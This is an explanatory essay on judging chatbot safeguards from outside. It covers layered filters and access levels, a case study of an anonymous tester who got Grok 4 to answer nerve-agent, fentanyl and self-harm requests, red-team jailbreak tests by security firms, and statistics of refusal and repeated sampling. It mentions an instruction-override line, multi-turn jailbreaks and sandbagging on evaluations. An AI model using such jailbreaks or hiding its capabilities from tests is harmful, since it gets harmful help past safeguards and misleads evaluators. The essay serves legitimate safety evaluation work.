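# Judging a chatbot's safeguards from outside: user reports, covert tests and developers' safety claims

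## What safeguards are and what an outside tester can see

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model, which is a program that writes text in reply to text, and the measures its developer has built into and around that model. Safeguards, or guardrails, are the measures meant to stop the chatbot from helping anyone do serious harm, for example by explaining how to make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network. A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines a request. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past safeguards that would stop the same request if it were stated plainly.

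People outside the companies regularly check whether safeguards work. Users post screenshots. Journalists and watchdog groups run covert tests, using ordinary accounts without telling the developer. Specialists do red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. When one of these people publishes a harmful answer, the company often replies that it tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in the summer of 2025, after an anonymous user posted about its model Grok 4. Such exchanges are hard to judge, partly because the two sides are usually talking about different tests.

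### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A commercial chatbot may have up to six layers of safeguards. Products differ, and the order given here is simplified, but documents from xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI give a fair picture of the usual arrangement.

Safeguards can start with the user's account. A company can verify a user's identity, estimate their age and track their earlier behaviour, then treat users differently on that basis. Some of these differences are described in system cards, also called model cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two products share identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is for people and organisations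 that Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. Two people can therefore type the same words on the same day and get different replies, so a second user's failure to reproduce a harmful answer does not by itself show that the first report was false.

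An input filter is a separate program that checks the request and can block it before the main model answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's filter against hacking works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the intermediate values that the main model computes while it processes the text. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity then goes to a separately trained language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. After a block, most interfaces pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so someone testing Fable 5.1 on hacking may be grading answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

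The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's message. xAI put its basic refusal policy into Grok 4's system prompt and reports that this greatly reduced the rate at which the model answered harmful requests. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt, leaving out its production filters both times. Through the API, which programmers use to access the model directly, and with no system prompt, 94.67 per cent of replies were harmless. On the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of the real system prompt, 99.53 per cent were. The share of replies that gave some harmful help therefore fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210. (Anthropic grades strictly here, and some of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but went on to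 give procedural detail.) In longer conversations about child safety, the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout rose from 84 to 100 per cent. Outsiders can sometimes read system prompts, since Anthropic prints them in its online documentation and xAI publishes those of its consumer products.

Developers also train models to recognise and decline harmful requests, and this refusal training is the only safeguard inside the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's set of hacking-related jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card, OpenAI cautions that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer of its safeguards, because it runs them on the main model without the filters it uses in production.

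An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists filters on both inputs and outputs for queries about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. When the company's filters for biological and chemical weapons activate, the user gets a brief message declining to answer, which can look much like a refusal by the model.

After a conversation ends, a company can search its records for misuse and act against the user. OpenAI counts offline detection and "threat disruption" among its layers of safeguards. *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of an OpenAI blog post, mentions disabling an account, banning the same person's other accounts and blocking attempts to open new ones. A tester who logs off after taking a screenshot doesn't see any of these measures.

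The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, sorts all these measures by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep that person out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. Outside tests mostly probe system safeguards.

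### What one reply shows

An outsider sees the request and the final reply. If the reply contains harmful help, no layer stopped it for that account on that occasion. This is solid evidence, and collecting it does not require the company's permission. But the reply does not show which layer should have caught the request, or why that layer did not.

A chatbot may answer a request that a tester expected it to refuse for several reasons. The filter may have missed the wording, or someone may have switched it off by mistake. There may have been no filter for the subject. In August 2025, xAI had filters for biological and chemical weapons but relied on its refusal policy for hacking, because it judged current models to be much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. Or the company may have meant to allow the answer. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code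 for any user, but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. xAI reserves the option to let its models answer even restricted requests when the information is easy to find through an internet search. If a tester counts such an answer as a failure and the company counts it as intended, they disagree about policy, and more testing won't resolve that.

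A refusal is also ambiguous, because it may come from the model or from a filter, and it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards on the commercial product can hide the full extent of a model's abilities from evaluators who can test only that product. They add that an evaluator who can read the system prompt may be able to tell whether a model is unable to answer or has been instructed not to.

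### Three questions that disputes run together

In public arguments about chatbots, people tend to treat three questions as one: what the model could help someone do, whether the product people use refuses to help, and whether the company tested either.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model could help with. It may use exam questions, practical tasks or a study of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with other available sources. In its uplift studies, the British institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, compares the chatbot with existing tools such as internet search. Developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations with safeguards off, because safeguards can hide what the model can do. xAI states that it runs them this way. In Anthropic's hacking evaluations, Fable's filters fired consistently, so Fable scored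 almost the same as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over flagged requests. Anthropic therefore reports the hacking results of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, to show what the underlying model can do. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer who published only results with safeguards on would make a system look less dangerous than it might prove after a successful jailbreak.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether a deployed system's safeguards stop harmful requests. The usual measure is the answer rate, which is the percentage of requests the system should refuse that it answers instead. Some sources call this the violation rate or attack success rate, and Anthropic's harmless response rate is roughly 100% minus the answer rate. The AI Security Institute advises developers to begin by turning rules for users into testable requirements for safeguards. For example, "Users may not use the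 model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing so". xAI has set a numerical requirement of this kind and will deploy a system only if the answer rate on an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry queries is below 1 in 20. A product can meet that standard and still answer some of those queries, so one harmful answer does not prove that xAI missed its target.

Nobody can tell from a chatbot's replies whether the company ran either kind of test. The evidence has to come from documents, staff or outsiders who took part.

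The table sets dangerous-capability testing against the behaviour of the product. All four combinations are possible.

| | The product refuses harmful requests | The product answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| **The company ran dangerous-capability evaluations** | The company has measured what the model could help with, and the safeguards hold. | The company has measured what the model could help with, and the product has weak safeguards. |
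| **The company ran none** | The safeguards hold, but the company has not measured what a jailbreak would release. | The product has weak safeguards, and the company has not measured how much harm they let through. |

A company can truthfully say "we tested the model" even when its product still answers harmful requests, so a user who gets a harmful answer cannot infer that nobody tested the model. But the company's statement doesn't rebut the user's report, and it may even count against the company. The results of capability evaluations are meant to guide how strong the safeguards need to be. Anthropic, for example, uses tiers of cyber risk to decide which protections it must develop before a broad release. A company that found a dangerous capability and then released a product that readily shares it arguably has less excuse than a company that never looked.

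### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends on what the company lets the tester reach.

- **Consumer app:** the final reply that an ordinary account receives, with the product's safeguards in place.
- **API:** replies to large numbers of requests, often under a system prompt of the tester's choosing, though the company's filters may still run.
- **Model with safeguards off:** what the model could help with if every safeguard failed.
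- **Model weights:** the model's inner workings, and abilities that appear only when the tester retrains it or alters its internal state.
- **Internal documents and staff:** which tests the company ran, what it found, and where its safeguards were actually switched on.

Researchers have terms for part of this list. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read replies. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the model's internals, and white-box access gives access to the whole system. These terms describe how much access the tester has and don't indicate whether safeguards are on. Charnock and colleagues count access to a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training to refuse, as black-box because the tester still only sends requests and reads replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers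 material about the model, such as documentation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the weakest form of access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and the results reflect how that system behaves in practice. That is right, but only for the version the tester queried. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate differed by almost five percentage points between the bare API and claude.ai, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold for the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them.

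According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rest on public products and public information. They argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether the company softened or withheld bad results, and they want auditors to see governance records and interview staff as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a recent case that suggests why this access matters. Anthropic disclosed in its own report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. A tester with a consumer account could not have found the fault, because ordinary users' requests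 did not pass through those platforms.

A screenshot, a batch of test requests, a covert investigation, a model card and an evaluation with the developer's help each come from a different point on that list. Anyone judging the safeguards has to work out which conclusions each kind of evidence can support.

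## An anonymous user's report on Grok 4, July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in the middle of a scandal over its predecessor. Earlier that week, after a change to its system prompt, Grok 3 had started producing antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, tried the new model the next day and noted that it had come out without a model card. Programmers could reach Grok 4 through the API, and anyone else could use it by paying $30 a month.

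On 10 and 11 July a user tested Grok 4 with a series of dangerous requests and posted the results on LessWrong, a public forum where AI risk is a common topic. The post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), was the user's first there. They described themselves as a longtime reader and a safety tester, and gave no real name or employer. The same person posts on X as Eleventh Hour, according to Creative Collaboration's *Grok 4 passes Claude, DeepSeek in LLM rankings despite safety concerns* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article.

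### The seven examples

xAI advertised Grok as "unfiltered", and the tester had no complaint about pornography or politically incorrect opinions. They wanted to know whether the model would help with things that no reasonable reading of "unfiltered" covers. They say they avoided role play, social engineering and gradual escalation. The most elaborate thing they report trying was a line asking the model to disregard other instructions, together with weak claims of an educational purpose. Every major chatbot has jailbreaks if someone tries hard enough, the tester argues, and this was something else, because Grok 4 had "no jail to break out of".

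| Subject | What the tester published | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Tabun, a nerve agent | A summary of the model's reasoning and a redacted excerpt from several pages of instructions | The request referred to the agent indirectly. Grok 3 had also answered under some conditions. |
| VX, another nerve agent | A redacted excerpt from the answer | The tester shows none of the model's reasoning. |
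| Fentanyl | Two lines of reasoning and a short redacted excerpt | Earlier messages in the conversation had already mentioned the drug. |
| Extremist propaganda in Arabic | A description of the answer and short quotations | Grok 3 did the same under most conditions, by the tester's account. |
| A nuclear weapon | The opening of the answer | The model called its answer simplified and left out precise measurements. The tester concedes that it was not very actionable. |
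| Plague bacteria | A remark that the model was willing to help, and a description of its reasoning | Mashable reported that Grok could not find enough information to help. |
| Self-harm | An excerpt from the answer | The request was vague, and the model took it to be about suicide. |

The tester did not try prompts about malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons. They had no interest in the content of the instructions and don't claim to have checked whether any would work.

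In an update on 15 July, the tester reported that some "rudimentary" keyword filters had appeared, which they understood to cover chemical, biological and self-harm queries. The filters did not stop any of the methods in the post. In a second update on 16 July, the tester said they had spoken briefly with Vincent Stark of xAI's safety staff, passed on further findings, and seen no more fixes.

### What the examples support

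The tester makes several claims at once, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

The best supported is that Grok 4 gave harmful answers. For six of the seven subjects the tester reproduces at least some of the answer. The nuclear case is weaker than the others because the model held details back, and the plague case is weaker still. That leaves five cases in which, if the excerpts are genuine, every layer of safeguards failed on that occasion. (Seven hand-picked examples can't show how often this happened.)

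The requests may not have been as plain as the tester suggests. One referred to its subject indirectly, and another came in the middle of a longer conversation. The tester doesn't report trying the bluntest version of either, which Grok 4 might have refused, so it is unclear whether either counts as a jailbreak. This is a weak defence for xAI, though, because the wording took almost no skill.

The tester also claims that the model "knows exactly what it's being asked to do and does it anyway." Grok 4 is a reasoning model, meaning that it generates working text before it answers, and users see a summary of that text. The summary for tabun described the request as dangerous and illegal and included the option of giving only historical or general information. The summary for fentanyl included the point that making the drug without a licence is illegal.

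These excerpts make it unlikely that the model misunderstood those two requests, but they are poor evidence of why it answered. Willison pointed out that xAI hides the raw reasoning, so the tester saw only a summary. In the plague case, even the summary was unrelated to the question and described a search on X for xAI's own announcements. There is also a more ordinary explanation than indifference to harm. A model can learn from ordinary text that nerve agents are dangerous and illegal, and if nobody has trained or instructed it to decline such requests, it will mention the danger and then answer.

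The examples don't fully support the title's claim that Grok 4 has "no meaningful safety guardrails". The nuclear answer shows some restraint. The tester left three important subjects untested, including advanced biological weapons, yet writes that nothing would reasonably stop the model from helping with those weapons. In the comments under the post, someone who appears to be the tester said instead that xAI had meant its filters to catch these requests, but the filters worked poorly. A user who has just received a harmful answer can't tell whether the safeguards failed or never existed, but the two possibilities suggest different things about the company. The examples do support a narrower but still serious finding that on 10 and 11 July, Grok 4's safeguards did not reliably stop a user who made very little effort, even on subjects as obvious as nerve agents.

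The weakest claim is that xAI did little meaningful red teaming before release. The tester says only that this "appears" to be so, citing the test results, the speed of development and the lack of a model card. The card was indeed missing, as Willison noted on 10 July and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune a week later, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. But a company can test without publishing the results, and red teaming finds faults but doesn't fix them, so neither the missing card nor the faulty product shows that xAI did little red teaming.

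Other people drew similar conclusions from similar evidence under their own names. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to a system prompt could not have caused outbursts like Grok 3's in other companies' models, and that xAI's approach to safety must therefore be much looser than its competitors'. Bicking is more careful than the anonymous user because he compares Grok 3 with other developers' models, but he still infers a company's habits from its product's behaviour.

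Some press coverage took the inference further. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had said on X that it was "false" to claim the company ran no dangerous-capability evaluations. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* cited the LessWrong post against his denial. Both could be right, because Hendrycks was talking about tests of what the model could do, while the tester had shown what the product would do. Futurism also conceded that nobody outside xAI could say whether the company had tested beforehand.

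### What anonymity changes

The tester had no earlier work on the site under that name for readers of the post to check. Readers also could not find out whether the tester worked for a competitor or had some other reason to embarrass xAI. If the excerpts had turned out to be invented, the tester would have lost a new account and perhaps the reputation of a pseudonym on X. None of this shows that the report was false, but readers lacked the usual reasons to take the tester's word. Journalists did not always make this clear. Mashable called the tester an "X user", while Futurism called them a "researcher".

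LessWrong's own checks could not fill the gap. A commenter who helps run the site explained that its staff pass posts from first-time accounts through language models, which look for spam and machine-written text, and that human moderators see the result. Those checks have no bearing on whether a post is true. In this case they partly failed too, because OpenAI's API refused to process the post and flagged it as a possible breach of usage policy. So one company's filter blocked a redacted discussion of the answers that another company's product had given in full. (It was also a false alarm, since a moderator checking a post for spam is not trying to make a nerve agent.)

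The main reason to take the post seriously is that other people could repeat the test, even though the tester was anonymous. The tester named the product, dated the tests, and quoted or described the requests. Anyone with $30 could have tried something similar that week, so a fabricated report would have been easy to expose. A report from an anonymous employee about events inside xAI would be much harder to assess, because outsiders would have no test to repeat.

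Others had little time to repeat the tests. According to the tester, xAI had added filters by 15 July, four days after the tests ended. Anyone who tried the same requests later was testing a different system, so a refusal would have proved little about the original report. As a precaution, the tester also redacted the answers, as they should have, and described several of the requests only loosely, so a stranger could repeat the general approach more easily than the exact test.

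xAI was in a better position than anyone to check. If it kept records of the conversations, it could have looked them up, and the tester claims to have given a named member of its staff further details. An impostor would have taken a risk in naming him, since he could have denied the conversation. The tester's description of the new filters also holds up fairly well. When xAI published its model card in August, the card listed filters for all three of the subjects that the tester had mentioned.

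Mashable also stated that xAI knew of the problems and had updated Grok to deal with "problematic responses". This may well refer to fixes for other faults that xAI announced at about the same time, though it would come close to confirming the tester's findings if it referred to them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI described two of these other faults. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme. The second fault arose when someone asked what it thought, and Willison had found that on controversial topics it sometimes searched for Musk's posts. On 15 July Willison (2025) reproduced a new instruction in the system prompt, which told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Neither the faults nor the new instruction concerned weapons, drugs or suicide.

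### What other testers found that month

Nobody in the comments under the post reports repeating the requests. Mashable relayed the results without describing any test of its own. No one appears to have published a failed attempt to reproduce the results, but this only weakly supports them, because there is little sign that people tried and reported back. Two companies published tests of Grok 4 within days of its release. Both sell security services for AI systems, and an alarming result about a famous new model is good advertising for them.

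The larger test was SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), published on 14 July. The company ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that SplxAI's own product had "hardened" by rewriting it after each round of failures. With no system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.42 per cent on the company's safety scale, against 18.04 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Grok 4 scored 98.81 per cent with the basic prompt and 100 per cent with the hardened one.

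These figures need some caution because SplxAI does not explain how it scored safety and gives no results for GPT-4o with a system prompt. It also scored both models on "business alignment", roughly whether a chatbot sticks to its assigned job. With no system prompt, both scored zero, though neither had been assigned a job. This suggests that some of the scores measure obedience to instructions the model never received. However, the results are less favorable to SplxAI's own product than they might have been. The basic prompt produced nearly all of the safety improvement, leaving the paid tool room to add little more than a percentage point.

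If the pattern is right, Grok 4 had very little built-in tendency to refuse but would refuse when told to. That fits the more mundane explanation of the tester's results, and it agrees with xAI's later report that a refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. But it leaves unclear why the tester's requests succeeded. Judging by the references to the $30 price and to searches on X, the tester seems to have used the consumer product, which already had a system prompt written by xAI. Perhaps the July version lacked suitable instructions about dangerous requests. Or perhaps, once a prompt was in place, SplxAI's attacks were easier to resist than the tester's simple requests. SplxAI's article doesn't settle this, because the company tested its own prompts, not xAI's.

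The other company, NeuralTrust, announced two days after Grok 4's release that it had jailbroken the model. Its researchers used a technique that works over several messages and switched to a second one when progress stalled, according to SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken*. Together the two techniques produced instructions for a petrol bomb in 67 per cent of attempts, for methamphetamine in 50 per cent and for a toxin in 30 per cent.

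NeuralTrust's test doesn't confirm the LessWrong post, because it measured how well Grok 4 withstood a deliberate attack, whereas the tester claimed that no attack was necessary. The results are slight evidence against the idea that Grok 4 had no guardrails at all. If the model would answer anything, two techniques should not have stalled or failed in a third to more than two thirds of attempts. This evidence is limited, though, because some of the failures may have been answers too vague to count, and SC Media mentions no comparison with plain requests.

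The volume of coverage doesn't add much either. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), an automatically written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, lists five news articles, but all five cover the same NeuralTrust experiment. SC Media's piece summarises a report by another site, Hackread.

### The argument over whether refusals matter

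Most of the commenters accepted that Grok 4 had answered as described. They disagreed about whether it was important.

One of them objected that the post confused the causes of existential risk, the risk that AI permanently disempowers or kills humanity, with "brand safety", sparing a company embarrassment. The objector argued that the danger of a system built with current methods depends mainly on how capable it is. They said that any model fresh from its first stage of training will produce hideous text if prompted the right way, and that teaching it not to does nothing to stop a far more capable successor from taking control. They allowed that refusal training might affect efforts to use AI to supervise other AI, but guessed that the effect was small and slightly harmful, because a model that never refuses may be a more useful assistant for this.

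Another commenter, apparently called Igor, granted that capability matters more but argued that failing to block instructions for a nerve agent still showed negligence at xAI compared with other developers. The objector replied that "ignoring safety theater is not negligence" and that a company cannot be negligent for leaving out a measure that makes no difference to the risk.

The objection is reasonable as an argument about existential risk, but much less convincing as a reply to the tester, who agreed in the comments that Grok 4 posed no existential risk "yet". Someone could use a chatbot's help to poison a crowd without threatening humanity as a whole, and most developers' safeguards against chemical weapons are meant to prevent harms of that size. Whether Grok 4's answers would have given such a person real help is a separate question, but not one about brand safety.

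The tester thought self-harm was the most urgent case and challenged the objector on it. The objector replied that a straightforward answer was, if anything, marginally good, and that those instructions were clearly not hurting anyone. The tester answered that other wordings would get similar replies, especially late in a conversation, and that they had written the extra example, which they linked to, so that it would be short and work on the first message. They supposed they should try a conversation with a user plainly in crisis, but didn't know how relevant that would be. In another comment they argued that people in a fragile state could get such material far too easily, and that some resistance would at least slow them down. The objector's general argument is weakest here, because a person considering suicide doesn't need a very capable model to come to harm, and encouragement alone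 may be enough.

The tester also asked how anyone would know, if xAI did not publish its dangerous-capability evaluations, that some future Grok was not "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests to hide what it can do. This worry is closer to the objector's concern about more capable future models and has little to do with refusals.

A later commenter changed the argument over negligence by pointing out that xAI had since said its safeguards, rather than any lack of ability in the model, kept people from misusing Grok 4 for biological and chemical weapons. xAI also claimed that Grok 4 robustly refused harmful queries. The commenter therefore sided with Igor, reasoning that if those safeguards were ineffective, xAI had failed at something basic that it was trying to do, and either didn't understand this or was lying about it. The commenter added that they would have thought better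 of xAI if it had called safeguards on current models theatre.

This reply is stronger than the original charge of negligence because it relies on a standard that xAI chose, so people don't have to agree on how much refusals matter. But it holds only if the safeguards were ineffective in August, when xAI made the claim. The tester's examples come from 10 and 11 July, before the new filters. To show that the August claim was false, someone would have had to rerun the tests on the August product.

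## What a small number of prompts can and cannot prove

One harmful answer refutes the claim that a chatbot always refuses harmful requests, but no number of refusals can prove it, because the chatbot might answer the next one. The seven examples that the anonymous user published about Grok 4 were therefore strong evidence of a fault, but seven refusals would have been very weak evidence of safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call red teaming a type of "existence proof" when it is used to find bad answers without trying to measure how common they are.

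People usually want to know how common they are, though, and for that a tester has to count.

### What a run of refusals can rule out

Suppose a tester draws requests at random from a large set that a chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot's answer rate on the whole set is p. The chance that the chatbot refuses one request is 1 − p, and the chance that it refuses n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest answer rate that the tester can't rule out:

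p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 refusals, 3/n is a good shortcut because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Refusals in a row, with no answers | Highest answer rate still possible (95% confidence) | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 42.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
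| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

A chatbot that answers a third of all dangerous requests could still refuse seven out of seven. A tester needs 59 refusals out of 59 to support a claim that a chatbot answers fewer than 1 in 20, which is the limit xAI has set itself, and 299 out of 299 to support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one answer needs 93 requests instead of 59 to support the 1-in-20 claim.

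The same calculation shows, with the same confidence, that a chatbot that answers seven random requests out of seven has an answer rate above 65 per cent. A lower rate would produce seven answers in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. It takes far more than seven tests to show that a product is good, though seven can be enough to show that it is bad.

Testers often use a different formula, which takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts 1.96 times √(r(1 − r)/n). It fails badly when r is 0 or 100 per cent, because the amount added and subtracted is then zero. Seven refusals out of seven get an error bar with no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the chatbot always refuses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true rates. The formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate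 only 92.5 per cent of the time in tests of 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests.

They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval safe but wider than necessary. For seven refusals out of seven, the upper end is about 35 per cent with Wilson, 37 with the Bayesian interval and 41 with the exact one. (The exact figure is higher than the 35 per cent in the table because the interval reserves half of the 5 per cent for errors in the other direction.) The choice between them matters much less than avoiding the formula that gives zero.

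### Requests that nobody drew at random

These bounds hold only if the requests are drawn at random from a defined set, and the requests in user reports rarely are. The Grok 4 tester chose the subjects and the wording. Applying the formula to those seven examples would put the answer rate above 65 per cent, but that figure wouldn't describe any defined set of requests. A critic tends to pick requests that seem likely to work, while someone defending the company may pick requests so blunt that any product would refuse them. Even if both report their results honestly, neither can use a formula to extend them to requests they didn't try.

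Requests may also be too similar to count as separate tests. Ten rewordings of one question about a nerve agent, for example, are closer to one test than to ten. Bowyer and colleagues discuss exam questions that come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text, and show that the usual error bars are unreliable for small clustered tests too.

Even a large set of prompts can mislead if they are wrong for the purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another research group had written to represent breaches of AI companies' usage policies. The models that group tested answered between 31 and 52 per cent of the prompts when they were sent in plain form, but not all of the prompts were clear breaches. One only asked for an explanation of how adult websites sell subscriptions. Of the ten prompts meant to breach OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and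 colleagues judged one a clear breach, seven borderline and two fine to answer.

The mix of subjects also affects the results. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) drew 876 prompts from two standard collections of harmful requests. About an eighth of them concerned copyright, and these had by far the least consistent results and the highest rate of full answers, at 45.9 per cent. Dropping the copyright requests would make the same model look much safer.

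Hand-picked prompts are still useful evidence when any sensible test would include them. A company can't reasonably dismiss a request for help with a nerve agent as unrepresentative of what its safeguards should stop.

### The attempts that a report leaves out

A tester can also get a harmful answer from a fairly strong system by asking many times. If a chatbot answers a request with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 per cent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one answer. The earlier calculation uses the same reasoning, since 299 refusals can rule out a 1 per cent rate only because a chatbot with that rate would probably have answered by then.

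A screenshot of a chatbot answering a prompt it should have refused looks the same whether the chatbot answers every time or answered once after many attempts. Readers can't tell which happened without knowing the total number of attempts.

Experiments with plain requests, using no jailbreak, suggest that the effect is large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models. When they took a single reply to each request, with the randomness turned off, all but one of the models gave harmful replies to fewer than 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they took 10,000 random replies to each, the number of requests with at least one harmful reply rose between 6 and 60 times, and some models changed places in the safety ranking. A much smaller number of attempts can also matter. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*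 (2026), researchers made 100 plain attempts at each of 50 requests and, checking by hand, put the share with at least one success at about 42 per cent. (A grader that only looked for phrases typical of refusals put it at 100 per cent.)

Chouldechova and colleagues used the same idea to question claims about elaborate jailbreaks. They sent the plain versions of the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88 per cent, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others below 60 per cent. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because different graders produced them, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success credited to the jailbreak techniques.

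The formula must be applied carefully because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success and models how those probabilities vary. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1 per cent of requests on the first attempt. The first has a 1 per cent chance of answering any request, so at least one of 300 attempts at a randomly chosen request will probably succeed. The second always answers 1 per cent of requests and never answers the rest, so the chance of success on a randomly chosen request stays at 1 per cent however often the tester repeats it. Only repeated attempts at the same requests can distinguish the two chatbots.

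*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that attempts may not be independent, since successes accumulate at different rates for near-duplicates, random variations and attempts that adapt to earlier replies. It recommends that testers set the number of attempts beforehand and report the whole sequence. Otherwise they can stop when the result looks best.

### When persistence is the right test

A success on the 300th attempt can still matter. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. The first counts a request as a success if at least one attempt works, which suits an attacker who needs only one success. The second requires every attempt to work, which measures how reliably the attack succeeds. A safeguard can do well on the second measure and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

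It is realistic to assume that an attacker will persist if they can retry easily, keep an account open and recognise a useful answer. Someone writing malicious code can often do all three, because they can run each version and see whether it works. The assumption is less realistic for an untrained person trying to make a poison, who may be unable to tell whether the answer they got is correct. For a person in a suicidal crisis, the first reply may matter most, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant.

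The company's monitoring also matters, because it ought to detect a pattern like 300 requests about a nerve agent from one account. A tester who makes only a few attempts won't learn whether it would. But the attempts could also come from many people. If 10,000 people each ask once and the chatbot answers 1 per cent of the time, about 100 of them will get an answer.

### Why the same test can give two results

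A second tester who repeats a request exactly may still get a different reply, and this could happen for at least five reasons.

The same prompt can get different replies by chance. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen sent each of the 876 prompts 20 times to each of four small open models, using four temperatures and five random starting points at each temperature. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts received more than one label over the 20 replies. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the likeliest piece, the label changed for 5 to 12 per cent of prompts. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how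 the hardware does arithmetic and partly to inconsistent labelling. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 about 92.5 per cent of the time.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and ran without a company's filters, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial products. Measurements on those products used ordinary questions and found less disagreement, though still some. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of questions.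 Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent through the consumer website.

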